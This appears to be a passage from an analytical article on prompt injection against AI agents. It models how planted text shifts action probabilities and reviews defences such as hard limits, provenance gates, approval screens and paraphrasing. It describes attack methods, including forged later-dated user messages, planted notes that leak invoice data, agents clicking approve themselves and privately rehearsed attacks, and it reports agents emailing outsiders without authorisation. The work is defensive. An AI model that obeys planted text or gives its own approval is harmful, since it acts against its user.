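Planted text can make an action much more likely even when no attack succeeds in testing. If the text raises the action's probability from 0.001% to 0.5%, it multiplies the odds by about 500, but a tester who runs the case 100 times still has a 61% chance of seeing no successful attack.

Repeated tests can miss even more when an agent always takes its most probable action. If the agent is choosing between two actions, the tester will see zero successes whether the harmful one has a probability of 45% or 0.1%. But in the 45% case, a slightly better text could raise the probability above 50%, and the agent would then take the harmful action.

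In the Jev results, when the simulated attacker revised its text, the highest target probability it found rose by at least one percentage point in 59.8% of cases. Some of that increase was luck, but fresh calls confirmed an average rise of about 3.5 points. Even so, only nine more cases ended in success. Wu and Lim therefore recommend measuring probability shifts, decision margins and the attacker's share of the input. The attacker used the same probabilities to improve its text, so a developer might want to measure them without showing them to outsiders.

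This kind of testing is harder for agents that reason before they act, because an action's total probability is spread over every line of reasoning that could lead to it. A tester usually has to estimate that total from repeated runs. The tester needs about 3,000 runs without a success to be 95% confident that the probability is below 0.1%.

The harm each action could do matters too. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), describes attacks on an agent running Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model. The attacks succeeded 57% of the time on average across five attacker goals. One goal was to send a harmless email to a stranger. Another was to run a malicious program, which often succeeded and could have given the attacker control of the user's computer. The average counts these two goals equally, so it is a poor measure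 of the danger.

### The arithmetic of repeated attempts

If each attempt independently has a 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts is

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

But attempts may not be independent. If an agent always takes its most probable action and its entire input stays the same, an attacker who fails once will fail 100 times. To get a different result, the attacker has to change the injected text or find another case.

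An average success rate of 1% can therefore have very different consequences. The table shows the share of cases in which at least one attempt works.

| How the 1% arises | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every case has a 1% chance on each attempt | 1% | 10% | 63% |
| One case in ten has a 10% chance, the rest have none | 1% | 7% | 10% |
| One case in 100 always succeeds, the rest never do | 1% | 1% | 1% |

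*How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) works out how the share of cases without a success falls as attempts increase. If every case has the same fixed probability of success, the share falls exponentially. If the probabilities are spread evenly from zero upwards, it eventually falls only in proportion to one over the number of attempts, because success is almost impossible in some cases.

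In *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026) used this idea to forecast jailbreaks. They made 100 attempts at each harmful request, estimated how the chances of success varied between requests, and predicted the success rate after 1,000 attempts. Their average error was 1.66 percentage points, compared with 12.04 for a simpler method. They found that one attack on GPT-4.1-mini did worse than another on the first attempt but had overtaken it by the 15th. Ranking attacks by their success on a single attempt can therefore misidentify which is more dangerous.

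When CAISI repeated its five attacks 25 times, the average success rate rose from 57% to 80%. If every attempt had carried an independent 57% chance of success, the rate would have passed 99% by the sixth attempt.

Published attack success rates don't always show whether successes are spread evenly or concentrated in a few environments. In an older test of browser agents, Anthropic reported that improved safeguards reduced attack success against Claude Opus 4.5 from 8.0% to 1.4%. The 1.4% is the share of individual attacks that succeeded, and the attacker had 100 attempts per environment. If every attack had the same independent chance of success, the attacker would have succeeded at least once in about 76% of environments. If most of the successes came from a few weak environments, that percentage would be much lower.

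The average success rate matters to a company with many users, whichever pattern applies. If that rate is 1%, an attacker who sends one email to 10,000 similar agents can expect about 100 victims in every row of the table. The pattern matters more to a single user whom an attacker targets repeatedly.

### Making a costly action harder to reach

Telling the agent clearly what it may not do is one way to widen the decision margin. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian gave agents 100 email threads in which a colleague asked for both an internal task that the user had authorised and a message to an outsider that the user hadn't. GPT-5.2 sent the outside message in 65% of cases, GPT-5.4 in 34% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 6%. When the user added that outside messages needed approval, the rates fell to 12%, 0% and 0%.

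The experiment shows that a clear rule lowers the starting probability, but it did not test whether the rule survives an attack, because nobody was attacking these agents. When the same researchers attacked an email assistant, one of their tricks was to forge a message from the user with a later date than the user's restriction. An agent that believes the forgery may conclude that the user has lifted the restriction.

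Software can also require higher confidence before it carries out an action. In the final tests, a minimum confidence of 0.7 would have stopped all but five of the attacker's choices. Such a rule would probably also stop some legitimate actions, so it makes more sense for payments than for reading a page.

Training a model against injections can widen the margin, as SecPO does, but Chen and colleagues warn that stronger attacks may still defeat it. Such training may also narrow the margin in other cases. A Llama model trained with SecAlign replied to emails 85% to 88% of the time when the user had asked only for a summary, compared with 50% to 54% for the original model.

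A defender can also reduce *w* by limiting how much of the input an outsider controls. A hotel agent could receive star ratings and dates instead of full reviews, or read many reviews so that no single guest wrote most of the text. In the earlier invented example, where each of 20 details moved the log-odds by 0.2 in either direction, someone who controlled all 20 could change the log-odds by up to 8, compared with 1.6 for someone who controlled four.

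The Jev results fit this idea, since nearly all the attacks that overcame wide margins made up most of the tool result. But only a few such attacks succeeded, and Wu and Lim noticed the pattern after the fact. Surrounding a planted command with honest text also won't help much if the command is strong enough on its own or the decision is already close.

### Why a list of permitted actions is not enough

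A fixed list of actions stops an agent from doing anything its developer didn't foresee. Jev chose only actions on its list, but planted text still led it to choose harmful ones. Developers can rarely remove every dangerous action. For example, the user of an email assistant presumably wants it to send email.

The harm may not be visible in the action alone. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asks an agent to check invoices and send an auditor only the totals. A planted note gets the agent to copy the full invoice rows into a report, which it then sends to the auditor. The user had allowed the agent to email the auditor, but not to share the full rows.

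To catch such cases, the researchers built a gate, a program outside the model that records which files each new file came from. It blocks an action that would break the user's rule or whose history is incomplete. In 120 malicious runs, the gate reduced the number with harmful effects from 52 to 6 for a small Llama model and from 58 to 7 for a small Qwen model. With the gate, each model completed four fewer of 120 ordinary tasks. When the gate ran without the links between files, 18 of the Llama runs had harmful effects. CaMeL's tags serve a similar purpose.

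Limits on amounts and recipients are simpler. If a program rejects any refund above €50, no planted text can get the agent to pay €5,000 at once. An attacker could still request €50 many times, so the program also needs a limit on total refunds. If 1% of requests succeed, 10,000 requests would yield about €5,000 with only the €50 limit, but no more than €1,000 if the program also caps total refunds at €1,000.

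The same approach can limit what the agent can access. David C passes on a rule from a discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista that while a model processes someone's text, it should have only that person's privileges. *The Agent Clicks Approve* (2026) describes an experiment that submitted the same harmful action with broad and narrow credentials. The model made the same decision in both cases, but the credentials determined whether the action went through.

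### Asking the user to confirm

People can check things that a fixed rule can't, but they make mistakes too. Hossain and colleagues had 80 volunteers review an agent's requests, half of which were harmful. Each volunteer saw one of four kinds of approval screen.

| What the screen showed | Harmful requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
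| The exact action as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| The user's rule and a full log as well | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, arranged to show the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. The difference between the last two screens is uncertain, with a 95% interval from 20 points fewer harmful approvals to 4 points more. Even the best screen made a harmful action only about four times rarer, which for a rare action has about the same effect as lowering *w* by 1.4.

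Asking users to confirm actions may work less well in ordinary use, where harmful requests are rare and people get used to approving. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and files. In 80 of them, users had let the agent act without asking, often to avoid answering hundreds of confirmation prompts in a session. It therefore makes sense to ask only about actions that are unusual or could do serious harm.

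The agent must also be unable to give the approval itself. *The Agent Clicks Approve* describes browser agents that press the approval button after reading planted text, so no person sees the screen.

### Averaging over paraphrases

If an attack depends on exact wording, changing the wording might break it. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) describes SmoothLLM, a defence against jailbreaks that makes several copies of a prompt, randomly changes some characters in each and combines the model's responses. The attack may survive in one copy but should fail in most.

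Suppose a defender uses 11 paraphrases and accepts an action only if most of them produce it. If an attack has an independent 30% chance of working on each paraphrase, it succeeds against the majority vote about 8% of the time. If that chance is 70%, it succeeds about 92% of the time. So the vote helps against fragile attacks but makes robust ones more reliable.

Boix-Adsera and Tessler suggest averaging over paraphrases as a possible defence against model hypnosis, but their own results give reason for doubt. When they reworded the sentence around a list of animals, the log-odds for each wording *k* were roughly

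log-odds = c_k + s

where *c_k* depends on the wording and *s* only on the animals. Averaging over the wordings smooths out the differences in *c_k* but leaves *s* untouched.

Rewriting the attacker's text might do more, because it would remove typing errors and turns of phrase. But a faithful paraphrase keeps the mentions of the same animals and may keep the request for the same password. *PARSE* (2026) reports that paraphrasing works well on injections with distinctive wording but also rewrites legitimate statements of authority. *A Layered Security Framework Against Prompt Injection in RAG-Based Chatbots* (2026) reports that planted text can also affect the model that does the rewriting, and that SmoothLLM is slow and doesn't carry over to indirect injection in systems that retrieve documents. Rewriting seems to be the weakest of the measures here.

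### Rules borrowed from human staff

In March 2026 OpenAI described protections for ChatGPT modelled on the limits that companies place on customer-service workers. OpenAI looks for a "source", a way to influence the agent, combined with a "sink", an ability that is dangerous in the wrong context. For example, a web page is a source, and sending information to a stranger is a sink. The agent has to read web pages, so much of the protection applies to the sinks.

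OpenAI says most attacks it sees try to get ChatGPT to send private information from a conversation to someone else, and the model usually refuses. When it doesn't, a system called Safe Url tries to detect the transfer. If it does, it either shows the user the information and asks for confirmation, or blocks the transfer and tells the agent to find another way. The same check covers page visits and bookmarks in the Atlas browser, and searches and page visits in Deep Research. Apps that ChatGPT creates run in a sandbox, a closed environment that can detect unexpected communication and ask for consent.

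OpenAI recommends giving an agent the controls that a human would have in the same job. This advice is sensible if injection is influence, but agents differ from staff in ways that affect how tight the controls should be.

An agent can handle thousands of messages before anyone checks the total, and copies of an agent are more likely than human clerks to make the same mistake together. Suppose 1,000 clerks hear the same lie and each independently has a 1% chance of believing it. About ten will pay a refund, and hardly ever more than 20. Now suppose 1,000 copies of one agent read a lie that has a 1% chance of fooling them all and otherwise fools none. Usually no refunds are paid, but one lie in 100 gets 1,000 refunds, which at €50 each is a loss of €50,000. The average loss is €500 in both cases. A limit on each agent won't prevent the €50,000 loss, so the company needs a limit on the total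 refunds from all of them.

Using several different models may help less than hoped. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian took emails that an automated attacker had tailored to Claude Sonnet 4.6 and tried them unchanged on other models. The emails worked on Gemini 3 Pro about 93% of the time, GPT-5.2 about 89% and GPT-5.4 about 63%.

Attackers can also rehearse, often by testing texts privately on the same model that the victim uses, whereas a con artist who fails with a clerk can't erase the clerk's memory and try again. CAISI and British government testers developed new attacks on one set of office tasks, then tried them on tasks not used in development. The success rate was 81%, compared with 11% for the best existing attack, and the new attacks also worked in three other settings. David C advises companies to watch for failed tool calls as a sign that someone is refining an attack, but private rehearsal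 produces no failed calls on the victim's system.

Attackers don't always need to rehearse. The automated attacker that targeted Sonnet 4.6 could revise each email many times, but its first email worked 61.4% of the time. That attacker knew the assistant's instructions, which real attackers may not. The kinds of limits companies place on human staff are still useful, but a company should set them assuming the attacker has already found a text that works.

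Many of these decisions are the same under both accounts. The accounts differ mainly in what to measure and what to do about an agent that has read planted text.

| Decision | Hijack account | Influence account |
|---|---|---|
| **Where they agree** | | |
| Keep tools away from a model that reads untrusted text, where the task allows it | Yes | Yes |
| Set hard limits on amounts and recipients | Yes, because a hijacked agent may use all its powers | Yes, because some harmful actions will get through |
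| Require confirmation that the agent can't give itself | Yes | Yes |
| Test with attackers who revise their texts | Yes | Yes |
| **Where they differ** | | |
| What to measure in tests | Successes and signs of a switch | Probability shifts and margins as well |
| How to treat text without a command | As harmless | As a possible cause of harmful actions |
| Whether to lower the starting probability of costly actions | Little use once the agent has switched | Useful even during an attack |
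| Whether to reduce the outsider's share of the input | Only if it makes a switch less likely | Yes, because it limits the total influence |
| What to do after blocking one injected action | Stop the agent and distrust its later actions | Remove the planted text, check what the agent wrote after reading it, and perhaps let it continue |
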